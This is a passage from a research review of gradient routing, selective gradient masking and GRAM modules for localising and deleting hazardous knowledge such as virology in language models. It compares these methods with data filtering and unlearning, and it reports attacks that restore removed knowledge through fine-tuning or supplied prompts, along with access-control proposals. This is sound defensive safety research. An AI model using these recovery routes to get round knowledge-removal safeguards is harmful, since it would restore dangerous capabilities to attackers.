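Other readers doubted that developers would accept any loss of performance. One argued that earlier forms of modular training were never widely adopted because a network that shares all its parameters always performs better. Cloud and colleagues also think that if gradient routing fails, the most likely reason is that it reduces performance too much.

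Readers also asked for more baselines, such as maximising the loss on forget data while fine-tuning on retain data, and methods designed for forget sets with missing labels. The researchers answered that RMU could stand in for unlearning methods that do not try to localise knowledge. They had not known of the methods for missing labels and agreed that a comparison would be interesting. Maximising the loss on forget data is a more relevant baseline than their answer implies, because ERA itself pushes the original neurons towards a higher loss on words such as "tree".

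The masking itself can be applied to larger models, although it uses more memory when every parameter has its own mask. *LACUNA* (2026) uses data-dependent masks to place personal information in chosen weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It is designed to test whether unlearning methods can find those weights, not whether deleting them leaves a useful model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, using two adapters, one to keep and one to discard.

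### Capabilities that truly overlap

Better masks cannot help when two tasks need the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues still see overlap as a reason to use gradient routing. A filter that removes only texts about biological weapons might fail, because a model could learn enough about them from general biology texts. A filter broad enough to prevent this would leave the model useless for biology. Routing might localise a more limited set of capabilities, so that the model could still learn from the general texts. The researchers claim only that routing could plausibly offer a better trade-off, not that it avoids all harm to overlapping capabilities.

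Their experiments don't measure this trade-off. The 20 routed tokens in the virology test include "DNA", "cell" and "tumor", which are common throughout biology, and the comparison text was general web text. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much ordinary biology the model would keep. One reader thought that removing virology while keeping cell biology might be the hardest task they could have chosen, and suggested starting with fields that people already treat as separate professions, such as software and biology.

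The digit experiment gives some idea of how strongly networks tend to share features. It needed heavy penalties, which the researchers attribute to features that many images have in common, such as the curves in a 3 and an 8. They do not expect this to change with larger models. They thought weaker penalties might be enough when routing only a small fraction of the classes, but they had not tried it.

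If two capabilities overlap too much to separate, a developer might still be able to separate the tendency to use them. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing that a behaviour requires, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the behaviour occurs. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills but use them differently. Cloud and colleagues speculate that dispositions would be easier to localise than capabilities.

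When a developer ablates a module to remove a disposition, the rest of the model may have to handle situations that the module used to handle, and nothing in training ensures that it will do so sensibly. Further training can repair a model after a capability is removed. But if the developer has removed a disposition, the same training could change the model's tendencies again, so any repair would have to use only data with reliable labels.

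## Selective gradient masking and mislabelled data

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, gradient routing clearly outperformed data filtering only when some of the forget data was unlabelled. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well filtering works with the labels developers can get in practice.

### What filtering achieves with imperfect labels

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had another language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on biological threats, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. One version of the filter removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. The other passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which could clear them for training. Even with the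 classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice column leaves out WMDP-Bio questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the next column, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
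|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats. The researchers do not think 10,000 steps is a lot for a determined attacker, though suitable text could be expensive to collect.

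Filtering may work better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained without toxic text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests, and easier to make it comply by putting examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for behaviour that needs no such facts.

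### How much label errors matter

In one test, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Shilov and colleagues cite these figures to argue that filters discard too much useful text. However, the figures are for the word list alone, and the test included web documents chosen because the list had flagged them. In the final phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, with little effect on how well filtering removed the targeted knowledge.

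Missed documents may be a more serious problem, since larger models can learn more from a few examples. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research that found the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of dangerous documents will eventually, as data sets grow, let through enough for the model to learn it.

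*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by contrast, reports that filtering individual tokens gives a better trade-off than filtering documents, works without perfect labels and becomes more effective with scale. It also warns that the trend with scale could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses, and it recommends tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

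### Masking parameters instead of activations

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is Shilov and colleagues' version of gradient routing. It reserves one attention head and a few dozen MLP neurons in every transformer block for the forget data. This reserved module includes the weights into those units and the weights that carry their output back to the residual stream. SGTM treats training text in three ways.

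| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Only the module |
| Confidently labelled as retain data | Module set to zero | Everything except the module |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

Running some of the retain data without the module prepares the network to work after the module is deleted. After training, the developer deletes the module by setting its parameters to zero, with no repair step like the one in ERA.

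The main difference from Cloud and colleagues' method is where SGTM applies the mask. Consider one MLP neuron outside the module, with input $x=1$, incoming weight $w=2$ and outgoing weight $v=3$. Its activation is $h=wx=2$, and it adds $vh=6$ to the layer's output. Suppose that, on a forget example, the loss rises by 1 for each unit of this output. The chain rule then gives these gradients:

| Method | Incoming weight $w$ | Outgoing weight $v$ | Signal sent to earlier layers |
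|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Mask the gradient at the activation $h$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mask the gradients of the parameters | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Masking at the activation protects only the incoming weight. Forget data still updates the outgoing weight, which comes after the mask. Earlier layers also lose their gradient signal, a drawback Cloud and colleagues had noted. SGTM computes the full gradient, then discards the entries for parameters outside the module, so forget data cannot change either weight and the module's own parameters in earlier layers still receive an accurate signal.

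Shilov and colleagues also tested a version of SGTM that let forget data update all the outgoing weights. When they removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, this version had a worse trade-off between forgetting and general performance than full SGTM or filtering. A model trained with Cloud and colleagues' method, which also leaves some layers unmasked, did about as well at the end of training as a filtered model did a fifth of the way through.

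### Spanish stories without labels

Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and the same stories machine-translated into Spanish, so that they could control the label errors exactly. The Spanish stories were the forget set. The module had one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each block, and training on either language could update the token embeddings.

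When some Spanish stories were unlabelled, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at every error rate tested. It also had a higher Spanish loss and a lower English loss than the original gradient routing. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained only on English. But its English loss was slightly higher than the filtered model's, and about equal to the filtered model's loss after 80% of its training.

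Contrary to the web post on steering vectors, Shilov and colleagues also varied how many English stories were mistakenly labelled as forget data. SGTM kept its advantage in forgetting across most combinations of the two errors, especially when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Its disadvantage in English shrank as the labels got worse.

In these tests, every story confidently labelled as English was in fact English. A Spanish story in that group would pass through the network with the module switched off, so the rest of the network would have to learn from it and the module could absorb nothing. A developer therefore needs some reliably harmless data, though the rest can be unlabelled.

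### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the share of unlabelled forget data whose information ends up outside the module. Shilov and colleagues measure it by comparison with ordinary training. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish to find the Spanish loss to expect after a given number of Spanish tokens.

When 20% of the Spanish had no label, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, its Spanish loss equalled that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore

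$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx0.0067,$$

or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns from every forget token that the labels miss.

For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test on models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters and found that leakage fell consistently as model size increased. A relatively larger module cannot explain this improvement, because the module had 64 neurons per block in every model and its share of the MLP neurons fell from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest.

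However, the percentages may be too low, because Shilov and colleagues left out their usual correction to the output scores when measuring leakage. If ablation makes the model worse at Spanish than its remaining knowledge would imply, the comparison underestimates its exposure to Spanish. Spanish is also easy to separate because many of its tokens never appear in the English stories. A trend across an eightfold range of small models is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

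### Where unlabelled text sends its gradients

The absorption hypothesis predicts low leakage. To look for the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without masking, and measured the size of the gradient relative to the parameters, $|\nabla_\theta|/|\theta|$.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the rest of the network, and English stories did the opposite. The module's gradients were also much larger for Spanish than for English. Once labelled examples have shaped the module, unlabelled Spanish seems to update it most strongly.

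The gradients in the rest of the network fit the hypothesis less well. They were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish still updates parameters that should not learn it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these gradients matters as well as their size. For example, large updates in inconsistent directions could cancel out, but the researchers did not measure this. They also took their measurements after the languages had separated, so the results show that the separation can sustain itself but do not explain how it began.

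### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues next trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's classifier. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers added no artificial label errors, because articles on other subjects already contain some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

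They converted each loss into a compute penalty, using curves fitted to ordinary models of four sizes. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less compute. The penalty should be high for biology and low elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
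| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

At any given loss on general knowledge, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter. It also retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The penalty is larger relative to filtering, because all the models trained for the same number of steps and the filtered ones used the freed steps to train on other text. According to the table, the weak filter's general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with 110% of the compute, while SGTM's matched that of one trained with 95%.

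SGTM's higher biology loss could mean that it knows less biology than the filtered models, which could still learn some biology from articles with other labels, or it could come from damage caused by ablation. Shilov and colleagues found moderately higher losses across many biology tokens, not extreme losses on a few, which rules out only the crudest kind of damage. Repeating the experiment with military topics gave much the same pattern.

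The models were too small for tests such as WMDP-Bio to be informative, so the researchers could not check whether the models still gave useful answers about biology. Wikipedia biology is also only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and it probably makes up a far larger share of the training text than dangerous material would. With less labelled data, the module would have fewer examples for forming the features that absorb the unlabelled material.

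### How quickly biology returns

Shilov and colleagues tested relearning on equal parts biology and other text. The model unlearned with RMU returned to the unfiltered model's biology loss after 50 steps, compared with 325 for the weakly filtered model and 350 for both the strictly filtered model and the one trained with SGTM.

Because SGTM's general performance was worse to begin with, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models taken from earlier in training, when their loss on general knowledge was about the same as SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as many steps as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, then followed the same course.

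The fast start suggests that some of SGTM's extra biology loss was superficial, and Shilov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. The later steps are better evidence of removal, because SGTM resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never trained on the biology articles, even though SGTM had trained on all of them.

### What the model knows before ablation

SGTM could also give a developer two models from one training run, the complete model for approved users and the ablated one for everyone else. The version that removed biology most effectively was poorly suited to this, since its compute penalty on biology was 85% even before ablation. This was presumably because labelled biology articles could update only the small module.

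Shilov and colleagues tried a larger module with 256 neurons per block and let biology articles update the embeddings and the outgoing MLP weights as well. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before ablation and was 88% after it, somewhat below the 95% for filtering. The parameters that helped the complete model learn biology were shared, so some of the knowledge remained after the module was removed. Roland and colleagues later developed a method for several removable subjects at once.

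### Separation as preparation for unlearning

In the follow-up *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the module and tested whether SGTM makes it easier to unlearn knowledge by other methods. They trained six models with the same architecture on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. With more SGTM, the final-layer representations of biology articles became more distinct from those of other articles. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models.

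They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without using the module's location, and measured how much the loss on retained subjects had risen when the biology loss had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a method that directly raises the loss on biology, this rise was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

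Wybitul and colleagues held the data and the unlearning methods fixed, so the difference must come from the models. They attribute it to entanglement but acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties too. One is where the knowledge is stored, which SGTM is designed to change, and another is how much biology there was to remove. Each model's loss rose by 0.4 from its own starting value, and Shilov and colleagues' comparable model had learned biology poorly even before ablation. The same rise may therefore reflect the removal of different amounts of knowledge.

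Wybitul and colleagues also found a possible trace of absorption. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment drifted slightly apart from the other retained articles, although SGTM treated both groups alike. They suspect that unlabelled biology in the first group caused this. Because they never deleted the module, their results do not replicate SGTM's removal of biology or its low leakage.

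### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still be able to use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even then, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the abstract.

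Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, though they did not test it. Deleting the biology module leaves the general ability to read and reason about a text, which SGTM is designed to preserve. The danger depends on how much the model helps someone beyond what the document already tells them. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for harmful information can also read it without a model, so the extra help may be limited.

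If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer could use this weakness to control who has access to sensitive knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

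## Auxiliary modules for several capability profiles

A model trained with SGTM comes in two versions, one with its module and one without, but some developers would need more. A virology laboratory, a security firm and a school could all use the same general model, but each has reason to want different specialist knowledge in it. Four specialist domains that can each be on or off give sixteen capability profiles, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, are meant to provide all the profiles from a single run.

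### The case for access control

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a vaccine researcher may need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so may someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system. A model that refuses all such questions fails the researcher, but if it answers them all, an attacker can split a request it would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking questions. The wording of a question doesn't reveal who is asking, and anyone can claim a profession in a prompt.

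Wybitul proposes that developers sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and check users' credentials for each one. An identity check costing less than $2 per user might be enough for moderate risks, while the most dangerous material could require an existing biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. However, the scheme would link people's identities to their requests and could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

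The developer also needs a way to enforce the categories. Separate models would be the most robust option, since each would lack the withheld knowledge, but Wybitul considers it impractical to train and maintain dozens of models. Classifiers that check a model's output are available now, but they are sometimes less capable than the model, which attackers can exploit. A third option is one model with a module for each category. Whenever a module switches on, an external system checks whether the user may have that knowledge. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. Wybitul called this method entirely theoretical. GRAM uses a simpler control, in which the developer chooses the modules for each deployment in advance, so no system has to detect the subject of a question.

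### One core and a module for each domain

GRAM keeps a large MLP in every transformer block, the core MLP, and adds a much smaller MLP for each specialist domain. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core MLP, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. There is no learned router, because the label on the text sets the switches during training and the developer sets them afterwards. In a model with 800 million parameters, the core MLP has 6,400 neurons in each of 24 layers and each module has 640. One module has 49 million parameters in total.

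Roland and colleagues divide the training text into general text, which they call core data, and one auxiliary data set per domain. Training on core data changes different parameters from training on auxiliary data.

- **Auxiliary batches.** The core and the matching module process the text together, and the module always learns from it. The shared parameters, which include the attention layers and embeddings as well as the core MLP, learn from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
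- **Core batches.** The shared parameters always learn from the text. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one module chosen at random also takes part and learns.

If $p_{\text{as}}$ is 0.5, half of the virology batches update the shared parameters. Unlike SGTM, GRAM therefore deliberately lets some labelled forget data change the parameters that remain after ablation.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues again score each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of a baseline's training that the baseline needed to reach the same loss. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. For example, if the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and reached the tested model's virology loss after 6,000, the tested model scores 0.6 on virology.

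To find the step that matches a given loss, they fit a curve to the baseline's progress in each domain,

$$L(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of steps and the other three values come from the fit. The curve has no lower limit, so a model that beats the baseline scores above 1. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in compute ratio because loss falls ever more slowly during training. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and $s_0$ negligible, a model with a ratio of 0.6 would have a loss only about 5% above the baseline's, such as 2.63 instead of 2.50.

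A filtered model scores well above zero even on a domain it has never seen. Much of the baseline's early progress on virology papers comes from learning grammar, common words and the usual form of a scientific paper, all of which a filtered model can learn from other text. It falls behind only where the baseline's progress depended on virology itself. Topics in simple children's stories have little specialist content, which helps explain why filtered models scored as high as 0.78 on removed topics in the comparison with DEMix. A removal method should therefore score close to the filtered model, and a much lower score may mean that the method has damaged the model.

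### Setting the two probabilities

Roland and colleagues measured the effect of each probability on small models trained on children's stories. Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the score on core topics from 0.90 to 0.97 and on retained specialist topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Brief fine-tuning at that setting brought it to 0.97, so the model could quickly relearn almost everything that ablation had removed.

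The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, determines how well the core works with and without the modules. When it was 0, the modules never learned from general text, so turning one on lowered the core score from 0.98 to 0.87. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the score was about 0.93 in both cases. At 1, a module was on for every core batch, so the core came to depend on the modules and its score fell to 0.79 when they were all off. Raising $p_{\text{cr}}$ also lowered the score on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92, because the modules specialised less.

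They recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for $p_{\text{as}}$ and 0.2 to 0.5 for $p_{\text{cr}}$. SGTM has a similar conflict, because its module removed biology best when the complete model knew little biology. In GRAM, a developer can adjust this balance with one number, but each new value requires another training run.

### Removing story topics

The first full comparison used models with 26 million parameters and Simple Stories, the data set from the DEMix test. Four of the data set's 48 topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the core. The table gives compute ratios. For the last column, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

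| Method | Core | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| A fine-tuned copy per topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within about 0.02 of filtering in every column. The adapters score lower on removed topics, probably because their base model was weaker overall. Their core score is also lower, and the base model had less training because the adapters used part of the same compute budget. The lower scores on removed topics don't show better removal, since neither the base model nor the filtered model had trained on those topics.

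MaxEnt trains a finished model to make its predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed its effect. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

Samples of the models' writing suggest that ablating a GRAM module removes its topic but leaves the text fluent. In one prompt, a character wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. Both continuations were equally fluent. The models trained with Cloud and colleagues' ERA often became incoherent after ablation.

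Roland and colleagues also raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping those topics at 20% of the training text. The core score remained around 0.88 and the score on retained topics between 0.89 and 0.91. Scores on removed topics rose with the number of topics, from 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning and from 0.71 to 0.84 after it. With more topics, each module had less text to learn from, which probably weakened the separation.

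### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and general scientific papers. Three of the four auxiliary domains were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language chosen to represent a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. The general papers had the same format as the specialist ones, so a model without a domain would not score badly on it just because it had never seen a paper.

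GRAM roughly matched filtering on core, retained and removed text, and needed one training run where filtering needed five. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect. GRAM trained on Lisp at four times its normal frequency and on the other specialist domains at three times, with less general text to keep the total compute equal. Its scores on retained domains depend partly on this extra exposure.

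Ablation seems to cause selective damage. In three example sentences, the loss rose mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission" and hardly changed on ordinary ones. Roland and colleagues chose these sentences to illustrate the effect, so the steady core score is stronger evidence.

A developer can also partly turn on a module by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number rose, the model's score in the module's domain increased steadily to about the baseline's level, while the core score stayed flat. LoRA adapters allowed the same control.

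### LoRA adapters as a rival

The adapters in the LoRA baseline trained on a mixture of specialist and general text and had as many parameters as GRAM's modules. At 800 million parameters, this meant a rank of about 128, much higher than is usual for LoRA.

When every document had a correct label, the adapters did about as well as GRAM at retaining and removing the specialist domains. Roland and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA, but the July paper describes the two as comparable in this setting. In models with 100 million parameters, GRAM performed about the same whether its modules were MLPs or LoRA adapters, and fine-tuning a filtered base model also gave similar results with either type of module.

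Adapters have practical advantages that compute ratios don't measure. The frozen base has never trained on labelled forget data, so no setting like $p_{\text{as}}$ can cause it to learn from that data. A developer can also add an adapter for a new domain later, whereas with GRAM they must choose the domains before pretraining begins. Jin and colleagues avoid this restriction by adding removable experts to a finished model.

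The comparison may still have favoured adapters. Roland and colleagues point out that low-rank adapters suit a single pass through a small amount of specialist text and might do worse with longer fine-tuning. They acknowledge in their forum post that they did not test meaningfully different settings and cannot tell whether the two methods are similar in general.

### Switching on several modules

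GRAM did better than LoRA when several domains were enabled at once. With all four modules on, GRAM scored as high on virology as it did with the virology module alone, which is surprising because training had never used more than one module at a time. The LoRA adapters had failed the same recombination test.

The researchers don't have a clear explanation. One possibility is that adapters interfere with each other within a layer. Each adapter changes the weights into and out of the core MLP's hidden neurons, so the virology adapter's output weights also act on neurons whose activations the Lisp adapter has changed. GRAM's modules have their own neurons, and within a layer the model adds their outputs. Switching on all the adapters in the LoRA version of GRAM would test this. If they combined well, the advantage would have to come from GRAM's training procedure.

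Four modules that can be combined freely give sixteen capability profiles from one training run. The published comparison covers only two of these profiles, virology alone and all four domains together. The other multi-module profiles may well work too, although some pairs of domains could interfere more than others.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM also removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering and LoRA when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as core data, so their base models learned virology from it. GRAM trained all its parameters on unlabelled text, with every module on. After all four modules were ablated, its average score on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its core score was 0.96, slightly below their 0.99.

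This agrees with the earlier evidence for absorption and extends it to models with 400 million parameters and four forget domains at once. But GRAM did not work well in this setting until Roland and colleagues changed its architecture. They reduced the core MLP to 95% of the baseline's size and each module to 1.25%, so that a layer with all modules on was the same size as the baseline's.

Roland and colleagues conclude that modules unrelated to a text learn far less from it than the relevant module. The test doesn't show this, because they deleted all four modules together. Some knowledge from unlabelled virology text could have ended up in the nuclear physics module without affecting the result. A developer who gave a physicist that module would then also give them some virology knowledge. Deleting one module at a time would show whether this happens.

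The labels were also missing at random. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual documents, such as a virology paper written for engineers, and these may be harder for the module to absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors among questions for future work.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to test whether separation holds as models grow. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter and kept the specialist domains at 1% of the core data. At each size, they compared GRAM and LoRA with one filtered model trained on core data and virology. They trained each model three times at sizes up to 800 million parameters, and once at 2 billion and 5 billion.

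GRAM and LoRA stayed close to the filtered model at every size. All three scored lower on the removed domains as they grew, while core and virology scores remained near the baseline's. The researchers' explanation is that a small model improves on every subject mainly by learning general language. Larger models have already learned this, so their further progress depends more on text about the subject itself, which the filtered model lacks.

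Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The larger models' ratios are lower because they fall further behind a baseline that is also improving. For someone worried about misuse, the absolute level matters more, and an ablated 5-billion-parameter model may be more useful to an attacker than a small model with its virology module on.

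Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per domain. That is roughly a fifth of the specialist text the smallest model would have been trained on in one domain, but only about 0.2% of the amount for the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model might recover much more.

GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was unusually high and doesn't fit the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute it to a change in how they trained the model. Developers often process a large batch in parts and add up the gradients before they update the parameters. Below 5 billion parameters, GRAM used a version of this procedure that lowered its scores on retained domains, perhaps because gradients from general text diluted what each module learned. The researchers compensated by training GRAM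 on the specialist text more often. They corrected the procedure for the largest model but kept the extra training on specialist text.

One test at 200 million parameters, run without the extra exposure, supports this account. The correction raised GRAM's score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed its score on removed domains (0.70 to 0.69). The anomaly therefore has little bearing on removal. However, the filtered and LoRA models below 5 billion parameters also used the older procedure, and the baseline did not. In the same test, an ordinary model trained with the older procedure scored only 0.76 on the specialist domains. Comparisons between methods at one size are therefore more reliable than the exact shape of the curves for retained domains.

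### Attackers, benchmarks and chat training

The fine-tuning test gave the attacker little data but allowed up to 200 passes through it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with nearly 600 times as much text, so the test doesn't show how well GRAM would resist an attacker with that much data.

Loss was also the only measure of capability. It usually predicts performance on practical tasks, but it averages over every word in a document, so a model might retain a few important facts about a virus with little effect on its average loss on virology papers. Questions about hazardous knowledge would test for such facts more directly, though models of this size may be too weak to answer them.

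None of the models had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would reinforce the separation or erode it. If the modules were on during this training, the shared parameters could learn specialist knowledge from the training examples. If they were off, the assistant might not work as well with them once a developer switched them back on.

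Another limit is that the labels apply to whole data sets, so a web page about viruses counts as core data. GRAM keeps whatever the model learns from that page, as would a filter using the same labels. Better labels would not help where capabilities overlap too much to separate, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge.

### Interest from developers

*Gradient Routing Is Better Than Pretraining Filtering*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model that gives a pharmaceutical researcher chemistry and biology, a security analyst cyber skills, and a schoolteacher basic science without its dangerous applications. It cites Wybitul's paper as showing how gradient routing can provide this flexibility, but Wybitul only proposed the idea. GRAM is the first substantial test of it.

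Readers have also asked whether removal will remain useful once models can work out missing knowledge or learn it from a prompt. A reply under the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argues that it will, because an attacker would have to supply large amounts of virology text, which would take compute and which the developer could detect. This defence depends on the model running on the developer's servers, because the developer can't monitor the prompts of a downloaded model.

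Developers have so far shown interest in GRAM but have not publicly adopted it. AE Studio, an AI company, did the research with Anthropic, and Roland and colleagues stated in July 2026 that Anthropic had not applied it to production models. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work in a post on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to AE Studio (2026), he presented it as one of several methods that may be promising. Anthropic added a note crediting AE Studio the day after the post.

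Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, makes a stronger claim in the company's press release. He says the released model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The experiments support this only for average loss and attackers with little data.

For an open release, the developer would delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights. Training one model on filtered data would serve the same purpose without auxiliary modules. GRAM saves compute only if the developer also wants to offer the removed capabilities to some users, and LoRA adapters offer a similar saving when the labels are reliable.

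## Keeping memorised text and facts apart from general skill

A GRAM module holds knowledge of a whole field such as virology, but many removal requests are for something much smaller, such as one newspaper article, a passage from a novel or a person's date of birth. Several methods are designed to store verbatim text and specific facts where a developer can delete or edit them, while keeping language skill and reasoning in the rest of the network.

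Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, distinguish general knowledge from specific facts by whether it carries over to other contexts. Knowing that people are born at some time and place helps a model predict a great many sentences, but knowing that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio in 1769 helps with very few.

### Why memorised text is hard to remove later

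*Memorization Sinks* trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. A second version added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. The paper then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switched them off. This did less damage to the model when the memorised text was random. The ordinary stories were harder to remove, apparently because the model had memorised them with the same neurons it used for stories in general.

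A theorem about two-layer linear networks suggests why training tends to spread a memorised text over features it shares with other texts. Under certain starting conditions, gradient descent in these networks ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose a story shares ten features with other stories and has one of its own, all of strength 1, and the network must raise an output by 1 to memorise it. Changing the weight on the story's own feature by 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares. If the shared weights start near zero, changing each of the ten by 0.1 adds only about 0.1. Training therefore favours the second change, although the first would be much easier to undo. The proof assumes that general skill needs only small weights and that the spread-out solution still fits all the other texts.

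### Where masked gradients fall short

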